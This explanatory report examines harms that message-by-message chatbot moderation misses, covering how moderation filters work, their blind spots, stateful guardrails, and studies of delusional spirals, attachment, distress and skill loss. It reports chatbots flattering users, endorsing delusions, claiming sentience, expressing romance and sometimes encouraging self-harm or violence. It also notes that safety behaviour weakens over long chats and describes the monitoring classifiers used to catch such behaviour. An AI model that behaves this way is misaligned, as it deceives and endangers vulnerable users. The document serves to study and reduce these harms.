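# Harms from ordinary AI use that message filters miss, and how to detect them

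## How message-by-message moderation works and what it cannot see

Companies that run AI chatbots mostly check them for safety one message at a time, a practice called per-message moderation. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model that runs beside the chatbot, scores each user message or chatbot reply against a list of forbidden categories such as hate, violence or sexual content. If a score passes a threshold, the system may block the message, refuse to answer or alert a human reviewer. This suits text that is harmful on its own, but people can also be harmed by conversations in which no single message is objectionable. For example, someone may talk with a chatbot every evening for six months and end up lonelier, more convinced of a false belief, or worse at a job they used to do well.

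Harm of this sort tends to come from cooperative use, in which the user attacks nothing and the system does roughly what the user asks. Microsoft, which supplies a content filter with the AI models on its Azure cloud service, has an attack detector that sorts prompts into attacks and "No prompt attack". The second class is close to the idea of cooperative use. It covers requests in line with the system's intended use, such as one for the top conclusions from yesterday's meeting. The detector checks only for attacks, so it does nothing further with prompts in this class.

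Three other kinds of detection try to identify harms from cooperative use. Trajectory monitors track information across turns (a turn is one user message plus the system's reply) and respond to the accumulated pattern. Conversation-arc classifiers process a whole conversation and give one judgement on its course. Wellbeing metrics measure how people fare, such as how lonely or dependent they are, instead of analysing the text. What each method adds depends on what ordinary moderation already does and which of its gaps a developer could close without these methods.

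### The path of one message

In a product with all three safeguards, an input classifier first checks the user's question, then the chatbot, which is trained to refuse certain requests, responds, and finally an output classifier checks the reply. Developers layer safeguards because any one of them can fail. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

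OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that can classify both the user's text and the chatbot's reply, with separate results for each. Each result includes a yes-or-no flag and thirteen category scores between 0 and 1, which express the model's confidence that the text belongs in each category. The categories cover harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with subdivisions such as self-harm/intent, for a speaker who expresses an intention to hurt themselves. A developer has to write the rule that turns these results into an action. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a guide to using the model with NVIDIA's guardrail software, gives a simple example in which the chatbot refuses if the model flags the text or the violence score exceeds 0.5.

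Rules can be more graded than that. Microsoft's filter rates text in each of four categories at one of four severity levels, from safe to high, and customers can adjust the settings for prompts and replies separately. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available classifier, suggests a rule based on the classifier's confidence. The application automatically blocks a request that the classifier confidently labels as seeking help with cyber-abuse, and sends a less certain case of regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

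Wherever the developer sets the threshold, the filter will make some errors. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, and a perfect classifier would score 1. On test data from 2024 or earlier, the moderation model scores 0.950 on sexual content, 0.826 on self-harm/intent and 0.637 on threatening harassment. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the measure also depends on how common each category is in the test data. Still, they show that lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, even for the harms the filter was designed to catch.

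The chatbot itself sits between the two classifiers. Developers train it to decline harmful requests, but *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues) points out that such training is unstable, which is why providers add an external check on the output. Unlike the filters, the chatbot normally has access to the earlier conversation when it writes a reply, but this does not make it reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. Anthropic found a similar difference in tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in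 only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. Length alone may not explain the gap, because the multi-turn test also checks whether the model asks clarifying questions and avoids overbearing advice.

An output classifier that waits for the complete reply either makes the user wait too or lets them read the text before the system can withdraw it. Li and colleagues built a monitor that scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot produces it and stops the reply after *k* harmful tokens. A larger *k* means fewer false alarms and more misses. In their experiments, the monitor was nearly as accurate as full-reply classifiers after processing, on average, the first 18% of a response. This helps someone about to read a harmful answer, but it also shows that live moderation pushes engineers towards systems that decide on less text.

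### How much of the conversation the filter reads

The need for speed also affects how far back a filter looks. Inworld's *Moderation*, a guide for developers who use the company's speech and language models, describes one service for standalone text and another for conversations. The conversation service accepts up to 32 messages but by default classifies only the last one. Developers can use a setting called scope to classify the last several messages or all of them, but Inworld recommends the default for real-time chat because classifying more text takes longer.

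Even when a developer chooses "all", the classifier reads only about 3 kilobytes of text, or roughly 500 words of English. If a standalone text is longer, it reads about half of that amount from the beginning and half from the end. If a conversation is longer, it reads the first message and the most recent turns, and skips the messages in between. According to Inworld's *Create chat moderation*, the response doesn't indicate that anything was skipped, so the developer receives an ordinary verdict. In a conversation of 32 messages averaging a hundred words each, the classifier reads about a sixth of the text.

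Inworld's results also look more detailed than they are. The service uses OpenAI's thirteen categories, but each score is either 1 or 0, so setting a threshold has no effect. Six of the categories, including self-harm/intent, are always false because the underlying classifier cannot distinguish them from others. Text that the classifier rates "controversial" does not raise the overall flag, even when one of the categories is true. Inworld documents these limits and tells developers to combine the service with other safeguards, but a developer who skims the documentation could still set an alert on self-harm/intent that would never trigger.

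Moderation systems in early 2025 typically did not assess whole conversations. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them, including products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral. Five could not take a conversation as input, and the other five judged only the last turn or message.

### What jailbreak defences add

A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into producing content its makers have forbidden. Jailbreak defences use training and filtering to prevent this. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers because the training examples come from a written list of rules, which allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless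 questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less computation. A lightweight probe screens all traffic by reading the chatbot's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the conversation. The system refuses about 0.05% of harmless queries, adds roughly 1% to the computation required, and withstood more than 1,700 hours of attempts to find a jailbreak that works on every forbidden question.

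These are strong results against people who want forbidden content, but they have little bearing on people who neither want it nor get it. Ordinary moderation is based on the assumption that harm lies in a piece of text, and jailbreak defence adds the assumption that it may lie in an attacker's intent.

Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, collected 174 category definitions from 17 classifiers, benchmarks and usage policies and coded each by what it describes. Thirty were too vague to code. Of the remaining 144, 104 describe the model's output, 25 describe the user's intent, and 15 describe the user's own condition or the effect on the user. Fourteen of those 15 come from research frameworks for testing children's safety, which do not run on live conversations. The only one in a working filter is an OpenAI self-harm category. Its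 description best fits self-harm/intent, which Inworld's copy of the list never sets. The count does not measure how often each category is triggered, but it does show what the people who wrote the definitions thought a safety system was for.

### One message against the whole history

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, put the limit into a formula. They write a session as a sequence of turns

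S = (t₁, t₂, …, tₙ), with tᵢ = (uᵢ, rᵢ),

where uᵢ is the user's input and rᵢ the model's response. A per-message filter is a function g(tᵢ) that gives the current turn a risk score between 0 and 1 and takes nothing else into account. It raises an alarm in a session if the highest of these scores reaches a threshold τ. Mishra and colleagues speak of Conversational Risk Accumulation when three conditions hold together:

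- the session as a whole violates a policy;
- every turn stays below the threshold, so max g(tᵢ) < τ;
- some other function G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁), which also takes in the earlier turns, does reach a threshold of its own.

A more accurate g does not solve this, because the filter needs a different input. If a certain kind of reassuring reply occurs once in one conversation and two hundred times in another, the highest score is the same in both, since repeating or reordering turns does not change the maximum. A developer who lowers τ far enough to catch the long conversation will also catch the short one, along with every other harmless chat that contains such a reply.

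Mishra and colleagues had mainly misuse in mind, and they define harm as a breach of policy. In cooperative use, whether a conversation hurts someone depends on both the text, S, and facts about the person, P, such as their age, their health, whether they have friends to talk to, and what they did after they closed the app. Harm is then a function H(S, P). A text detector can guess at P, often quite well, because people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. But two people can have the same conversation word for word and be affected differently, and any detector that reads only text, whether g or G, must give both the same score.

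### Four reasons a harm goes unseen or unanswered

Messages may be harmful together even when none is harmful alone. Suppose a man asks a chatbot every few days whether a colleague's remark was a slight, and each time it replies that his reading is understandable. After eighty of these exchanges, he is certain that the whole office is plotting against him.

A filter may also miss harm contained in a single message because it has no category for it. For example, a woman asks whether she can stop taking her blood-pressure tablets now that she feels well, and the chatbot says yes. The filter checks for hate, sex, violence and self-harm, and careless medical advice fits none of these categories.

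Developers choose which categories a filter covers, and they can add missing ones. The fourteen categories in *Safety Nudges* (2026), a system that warns users about risks during a conversation, include one for relying on the model for medical or legal judgement where mistakes could matter. Egal and Taskin found that none of the 17 lists has a category for a user who discloses harm at someone else's hands. For example, a child who asks for help with volcano homework may mention that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Egal and Taskin then gave five invented disclosures to each of six consumer chatbots, and none of the thirty replies asked the kind of open follow-up question that child-interviewing practice recommends. All six chatbots recognised the harm when the child reported a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret. Egal and Taskin take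 this as a sign that recognition follows the existing categories. That is plausible, but thirty replies are too few to settle it, and a chatbot's answers depend on its training as well as on any filter's list.

Some harms depend on facts outside the text. For example, two users might ask for a strict training and diet plan and receive the same sensible one, but it could harm one of them, who is recovering from an eating disorder and has not said so.

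Finally, the system may flag a harm without acting on it. For example, a classifier might assign a self-harm score of 0.93 to a teenager's message about wanting to die, then log the score. If the score doesn't trigger a helpline notice or alert a reviewer, the conversation continues as before.

A developer could fall into that last situation without breaking any instruction, since OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy and "not as an automatic blocking decision". In OpenAI's own products, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context and can ban users or notify the police of imminent and credible threats to others. Egal and Taskin observe that every classifier in their audit produces a flag meant to block, filter or refuse, but suppressing a child's report of abuse makes matters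 worse. Anthropic's self-harm classifier instead triggers a banner that directs the user to a helpline. A central question is whether warnings existed and went unused in the cases of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, and Allan Brooks, who came to believe through ChatGPT that he had made a great mathematical discovery.

Two of these problems can be fixed without redesigning the filter, by adding a category or connecting an alarm to a response. The other two are structural. A filter that scores messages separately cannot detect harm that appears only when the messages are taken together, though one that reads the whole history may. If the harm depends on unstated facts about the person, no filter that reads only text can detect it, however much of the conversation it reads.

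The four are rarely so easy to separate in published incidents. Le Jeune and colleagues ran their ten moderation systems on 68 real conversations that had embarrassed or harmed the companies behind the chatbots. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 8 of them and Microsoft's filter flagged 33. When the researchers gave the general-purpose model GPT-4o the entire conversation and a list of ten hazards drawn from the incidents, it flagged 61, with 5 false alarms on corrected versions of the conversations. Much of what the commercial filters missed could therefore be detected from the text. But GPT-4o had more context and better categories, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. More than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information, which a filter often cannot recognise without access to the facts.

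### Filters that read several turns

Since that comparison, more providers have started checking several messages together. Mishra and colleagues tested two open classifiers that accept multi-turn conversations, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, on three-turn dialogues. Some were harmless, and people had written others to escalate gradually towards harmful content. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and Qwen3Guard 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the two kinds. A filter that accepts several turns may still use them poorly, but at least one uses them very well when the conversation is short and the harm is forbidden content. Other systems keep a running total of risk over many turns.

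OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can consult them in later, separate conversations. In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, the changes improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others, but OpenAI does not give the baseline rates. The notes expire after a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only for serious safety concerns. The work currently covers suicide, self-harm and violence towards others, so a safety summary would not record a user's gradually growing reliance on ChatGPT if the user never mentioned any of these.

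## Delusion, dependence and distress that build up over long conversations

A delusional spiral is a long conversation in which a user and a chatbot keep reinforcing the same false belief. It often starts with ordinary use. In chat logs that researchers later studied, one person asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which tests chatbots on simulated conversations, describes a common course in which the user moves on to personal topics, seeks approval for early delusional ideas, then withdraws from other people's views and treats the chatbot as their only confidant. Dependence may begin at this stage, and it makes the delusion harder to correct because nobody else is left to disagree.

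### How agreement comes to count as evidence

The user suggests an idea, perhaps only half seriously. The chatbot agrees and expands on it, so that a hunch about prime numbers is now described as a promising new theory. The user takes the agreement as evidence and comes back with more confidence and a bolder claim for the chatbot to agree with. The chatbot contributes to this cycle through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

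Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how fast the loop can work:

new odds = old odds × P(reply agrees | idea is true) / P(reply agrees | idea is false)

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that she has found a flaw in modern physics, or odds of 1 to 99. She assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a correct idea as with a wrong one, so each agreeing reply doubles her odds. After seven such replies, her odds are 128 to 99, or 56%, and after ten she is 91% sure.

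If the chatbot actually agrees nine times out of ten no matter what she proposes, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and her estimate should still be 1%. She also counts the same opinion seven times, which would be a mistake even with a fairly honest chatbot. A message filter would have nothing to flag, since each reply might be as mild as "That's a promising line of thought."

A more careful reasoner can still go wrong. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly to a yes-or-no question, starting with 50% confidence in each answer. In each round she voices an opinion, picking each answer with probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of data, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5. An impartial reply reports one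 of them at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever data best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π, the share of replies that are sycophantic, and counted the users who reached 99% confidence in the wrong answer.

With these settings, each supporting reply multiplies the odds by 1.5, so twelve more supporting replies than opposing ones are enough. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot (π = 0). It happens significantly more often at π = 0.1, and in half of all conversations at π = 1, where the replies contain no information and the user becomes certain of an answer because she happened to voice it early on. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that π was 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025. A chatbot that invented replies at random also misled some users,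 but fewer than the one that agreed with them at every value of π above zero, so agreeing with users does harm beyond that of the false replies.

This user is not quite ideal, because she wrongly believes that the chatbot is impartial, the same error as in the physics example. Chandra and colleagues therefore added a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how much. She spirals far less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the constant agreement makes the sycophancy easy to recognize. Restricting the chatbot to true statements also reduces spiraling but doesn't eliminate it, since the chatbot can still select facts that suit her. The informed user does worse with a sycophantic chatbot limited to true statements than with one that can make things up, probably because selective facts are harder to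 spot than invented ones. These results fit reports about Allan Brooks and about Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of flattery but carried on.

The simulation shows that a spiral requires neither illness nor faulty logic, but it doesn't measure how often real people fall into one. The simulated user gets all of its evidence from the chatbot, whereas most people can also ask a friend or look something up. The simulation best fits someone who has stopped checking other sources.

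### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families had. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where the model is known. The researchers found participants through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI, and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Because the study selected for reported harm and signs of delusion, its results don't show what share of all users are affected.

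The researchers read samples of the logs and defined 28 codes for user or chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. To check the model's labels, people labelled 560 messages, with three people per message. Agreement between the model and the human majority was 0.566 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the people was 0.613 on a similar scale.

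The model tended to overcount, which these averages do not show. In the half of the check that used randomly chosen messages, it found the relevant code in 49 of 280, while the human majority found it in 25, so many of the study's percentages are probably too high. Agreement also varied by code, though the researchers tested each on only 20 messages. It was about 0.9 for chatbots' romantic interest and claims of sentience, 0.24 for attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas, and 0.03 for chatbots' expressions of friendship.

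Averaged over participants, 65% of chatbot messages contained positive affirmation, 37.5% attributed grand significance, 29.4% endorsed a delusion and 21.2% claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their messages. Moore and colleagues give the overall share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic as "more than 70%" in one place and "more than 80%" in another, and their table of counts has no total to check these figures against. All 19 users expressed romantic interest at least once, and 15 did so in five or more messages.

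A standard filter could have picked up little of this. Moore and colleagues confirmed by hand that 69 user messages, roughly one in 2,600, expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm. A self-harm category covers these messages but not the 27,677 that the model labelled as endorsing a delusion. The model labelled messages using only four messages of text at a time, so filters miss delusions partly because they lack a category that a developer could add. But an alarm on single messages would be hard to use, because a message about awakening a conscious machine may be fiction or a joke. Moore and colleagues also advise against using their codes to sort delusional conversations from others.

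#### Attachment and longer conversations

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average for more than twice as long as they did after other messages at the same relative point. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, conversations continued for more than 50% longer. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience.

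Affectionate replies may keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot also talk longer and invite more affection. The analysis adjusts for how far the conversation has progressed but not for differences between users. One participant contributed 31% of the messages, so the link between affection and length could partly reflect the habits of a few people.

#### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

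Chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings after 66.2% of the suicidal messages. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, and chatbots discouraged violence after only 16.7% of them. It is unclear how often chatbots encouraged it, because Moore and colleagues give 33.3% in a figure and "a third" in their introduction but 17% in their results section, and their tables don't resolve the difference. Both numbers may be too high. People checked all of these user messages but only a sample of the replies, and in that sample a majority of reviewers confirmed only 3 of the 10 replies that the model had flagged as facilitating violence. The same was true of replies flagged as facilitating self-harm.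 The messages also came from few people. Two participants wrote five or more of the violent messages each, and three wrote five or more of the suicidal ones each.

### Who influences whom

Logs full of agreement do not show that the agreement changed anyone's mind. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages in the same 19 people's logs to study this. Their model predicts whether a user's next message will endorse a delusion:

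log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, and z₁ and z₂ are the accumulated influence of earlier delusional messages from the chatbot and the user, respectively. Each z jumps when a delusional message arrives and then fades exponentially. The β terms weight these influences. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

| Influence | Immediate strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
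|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user affects the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's effect on the user is weaker but lasts longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages have the largest accumulated effect on it, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message will endorse a delusion. Once a chatbot has told someone that a theory is revolutionary, that statement becomes part of the text it uses to write its next reply. Mehta and colleagues conclude that safety tests should check whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

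Removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the model made it fit the logs much worse. This shows that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user will write next, but not that they cause it. For example, a user who is becoming manic might write "go on", which counts as harmless, and receive a reply that spells out the delusion. If the user then openly endorses it, the chatbot's message predicted the change, even though the user may have believed the delusion all along. The labels also contain errors. When the AI labelled a user message delusional, people agreed with the label about two thirds of the time.

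### Newer models in the same conversations

Most of the identified chatbot messages in these logs came from GPT-4o, an older model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models would have replied. It used 677 excerpts (589 unique) from 18 of the users' logs, each up to 20 messages long and chosen because it clearly showed a particular behaviour. At every user message, the model under test received the original conversation so far and wrote the next reply, which an AI judge scored. The test then returned to the original transcript, so the model never continued from its own earlier replies.

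The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each of four behaviours, from the full set of sixteen. Each column uses different excerpts, so the figures can be compared within a column but not across a row.

| Model | Endorses delusion | Claims sentience | Romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
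| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (high reasoning) | 19.8 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

Every model looks good compared with the last row because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original transcripts, does much better here than it did in them. The original chats may also have included system instructions or memories that the test leaves out. It is fairer to compare the other models with the GPT-4o row. GPT-5.4 does much better than GPT-4o, while Grok 4.20 does worse on three of the four measures.

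Larger models are not reliably safer. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that avoids delusional talk may still respond badly to a crisis. Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed a delusion, but it discouraged self-harm in fewer than 6% of replies. Extra reasoning before the reply made little difference. In one case, a user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception". In its reasoning, the larger Qwen model treated the exchange as role-play in which it should make no scientific claim to sentience, but its reply described the plan as "the mission I was born for".

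OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since this test, so the rankings have probably changed. The judge was also imperfect, agreeing with people about as well as in the earlier study of the logs.

### Distress inside a delusion

A person in a spiral may need help for distress that has become part of the delusion. For example, they may come to see self-harm as a spiritual task. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects a chatbot's responses. The study used 40 reported cases to create 30 fictional users, each played by an AI model in two versions. Only one version held a delusional belief, but both became more distressed on the same schedule over 16 turns and expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or others in the last four. The study produced 4,200 conversations across all models and experimental conditions.

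GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to any degree in fewer than 5% of their replies to delusional users. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41% of its replies, and three smaller open models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B) did so in between 53% and 61%. In the matched conversations without a delusion, the rate was below 6% for every model.

The same three smaller models were also less likely to direct the user to help when the user was delusional. In the final four turns, OLMo-3-7B suggested professional or social support at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when the user was delusional.

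The weaker models could recognise the distress but often failed to act on it. When the researchers asked them to assess the user's state before replying, they rated the distress as moderate in at least 88% of the final turns, with or without a delusion, and then often did not follow their own assessment. This is similar to a filter that logs a high self-harm score and triggers nothing, except that here the chatbot itself makes the assessment and fails to act on it.

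Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the problem builds up as the chatbot accepts one premise after another. Longer runs of accepted premises were associated with fewer interventions in delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44), but with slightly more in ordinary distressed conversations (+0.26). If a chatbot has agreed for ten turns that the user is a chosen messenger, suggesting a doctor would contradict its earlier replies. These are only correlations, though, and the chatbots' replies shaped what the simulated users wrote next.

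Asking a model to check for distress before replying made it less likely to enable harm in ordinary conversations, but most of that gain disappeared when the user was delusional. Asking it to check for a delusion and plan its response made it confirm the delusion less, but the check was unreliable. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of turns that contained only distress.

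The experiment tested chatbots without an external filter. A separate self-harm classifier might well have caught the users' most explicit statements in the last four turns, but it would not have detected the chatbots' earlier agreement with them.

### Do safeguards weaken as a chat grows longer?

*DelusionEval* measures the weakening that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 in a later model, GPT-5.4. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before each excerpt, the model's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The two figures do not come from exactly the same excerpts, since only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add.

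The researchers adjusted for the share of earlier chatbot messages that showed the behaviour in question, because a longer history may simply contain more bad replies for the model to imitate. After this adjustment, each additional 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Additional messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

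Other models have become more cautious in longer conversations. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models a scripted conversation with a user who believes that reality is a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, they tested replies with no earlier conversation, after 50 turns and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more as the context grew. In comments carried by PC Gamer, Nicholls concluded that reinforcing delusions is a preventable failure, not an inherent part of the technology. The delusion in this test did not involve AI itself, but the one in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) evolves and is partly about AI. That paper examines whether models recognise that they have become part of the delusion.

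The decline in GPT-5.4 and the growing caution of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant are compatible if a long history gives a model both more evidence that something is wrong and more examples of going along with the user. In Nicholls and colleagues' script, every added stretch makes the delusion more obvious. In the real logs in *DelusionEval*, a few hundred extra messages may be mostly affectionate chat or role-play that makes the next such reply seem normal. Which effect is stronger probably depends on both the model's training and the conversation. Length alone is therefore a poor warning sign, and a developer has to test each model on long conversations to know how it behaves.

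### Do chatbots cause delusions or attract people who are already ill?

People have long incorporated new technology, such as radio and television, into their delusions. Someone who is becoming psychotic may spend all night with a chatbot because of the illness, and might have become just as ill without the chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) therefore uses the term "AI-associated psychosis", which describes the link without asserting a cause that researchers have yet to establish.

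Clinical records do not settle whether chatbot use causes these harms. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful, but these people were already in psychiatric care. Reports of people with no earlier mental illness are somewhat stronger evidence. Torres had no such history, but he was taking ketamine, which can alter perception by itself. The lack of a history also doesn't rule out other causes, since everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode.

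The experiments mostly test one half of the loop, the user's effect on the chatbot. *Lost in Delusion* varies what the user says and measures the chatbot's response. It gives good evidence that a user's delusion can change a model's behaviour, but it has no human users whose beliefs could change. The evidence in these studies for the chatbot's effect on people is Chandra and colleagues' simulation, which shows that the effect is possible, and the order of messages in 19 people's logs. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language in conversations with AI, comes closer to testing this effect. When the researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies to a running score of the user's delusional language, the escalation became much weaker. However, the study measured language, and people can use the same words with very different degrees of conviction.

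The logs include no comparable users who stayed well, so researchers cannot tell from them how many of the 19 users would have become as ill without the chatbot. An experiment that deliberately fed people's delusions would be unethical. Companies could instead follow users with similar histories before and after a change in how agreeable a chatbot is, and measure their health as well as their messages.

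Illness and the chatbot's influence can also both be present. Mehta and colleagues point out that mildly delusional ideas are fairly common, and that whether they are a clinical problem depends mostly on how much they preoccupy and distress a person and how firmly the person believes them. A chatbot that is available at any hour and agrees each time could plausibly make an already vulnerable person more preoccupied and more convinced. A detector could be useful whether or not the chatbot is sustaining the belief, but the right response may differ. Changing the chatbot's replies should help if its agreement keeps the belief going, but someone whose illness would continue regardless needs treatment.

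## Lost skill and handed-over decisions when the answers are good

A pupil's homework chats can harm her learning without containing any reply that a careful reader would object to, unlike the log of a delusional spiral. She asks how to solve an equation, the chatbot explains it correctly, she copies the answer, and after a term of this she can't solve one in an exam. A filter has nothing to flag, and a more accurate chatbot would not have helped her.

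Three things can go wrong when people rely on good answers. A beginner may never learn a skill because the tool does the work they would have practiced on. An expert may lose a skill through disuse. Anyone may accept advice without checking it, a habit called automation bias, which is harmful when the advice is wrong.

### Skills that never form

In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school took part in an experiment on practising mathematics with AI. One group used a standard chat interface to GPT-4, another used a version meant to protect learning, and a third worked without AI (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). The experiment covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

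During practice, grades were 48% higher with the standard chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the protective version, which gave hints instead of answers. When the researchers took the tools away, pupils who had used the standard chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils who had used the protective version did about as well on the later test as those without AI. The practice grades alone would have made both chatbots look successful.

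GPT-4 could make mistakes, so wrong explanations may account for some of the loss. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) largely removed this possibility by giving the AI the correct solutions in advance. Adults recruited online worked through fraction or reading problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same three final problems alone.

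| Experiment | People analysed | Final problems solved, AI group / control | Final problems skipped, AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by asking the AI for answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. The second experiment instead used a pretest without AI, and the gap between the groups in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

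It is also unclear what these people lost, since adults do not forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The control group had just had more practice, and the AI group may have felt less inclined to try once the help was gone, because wrong answers carried no penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. They tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts until the next day.

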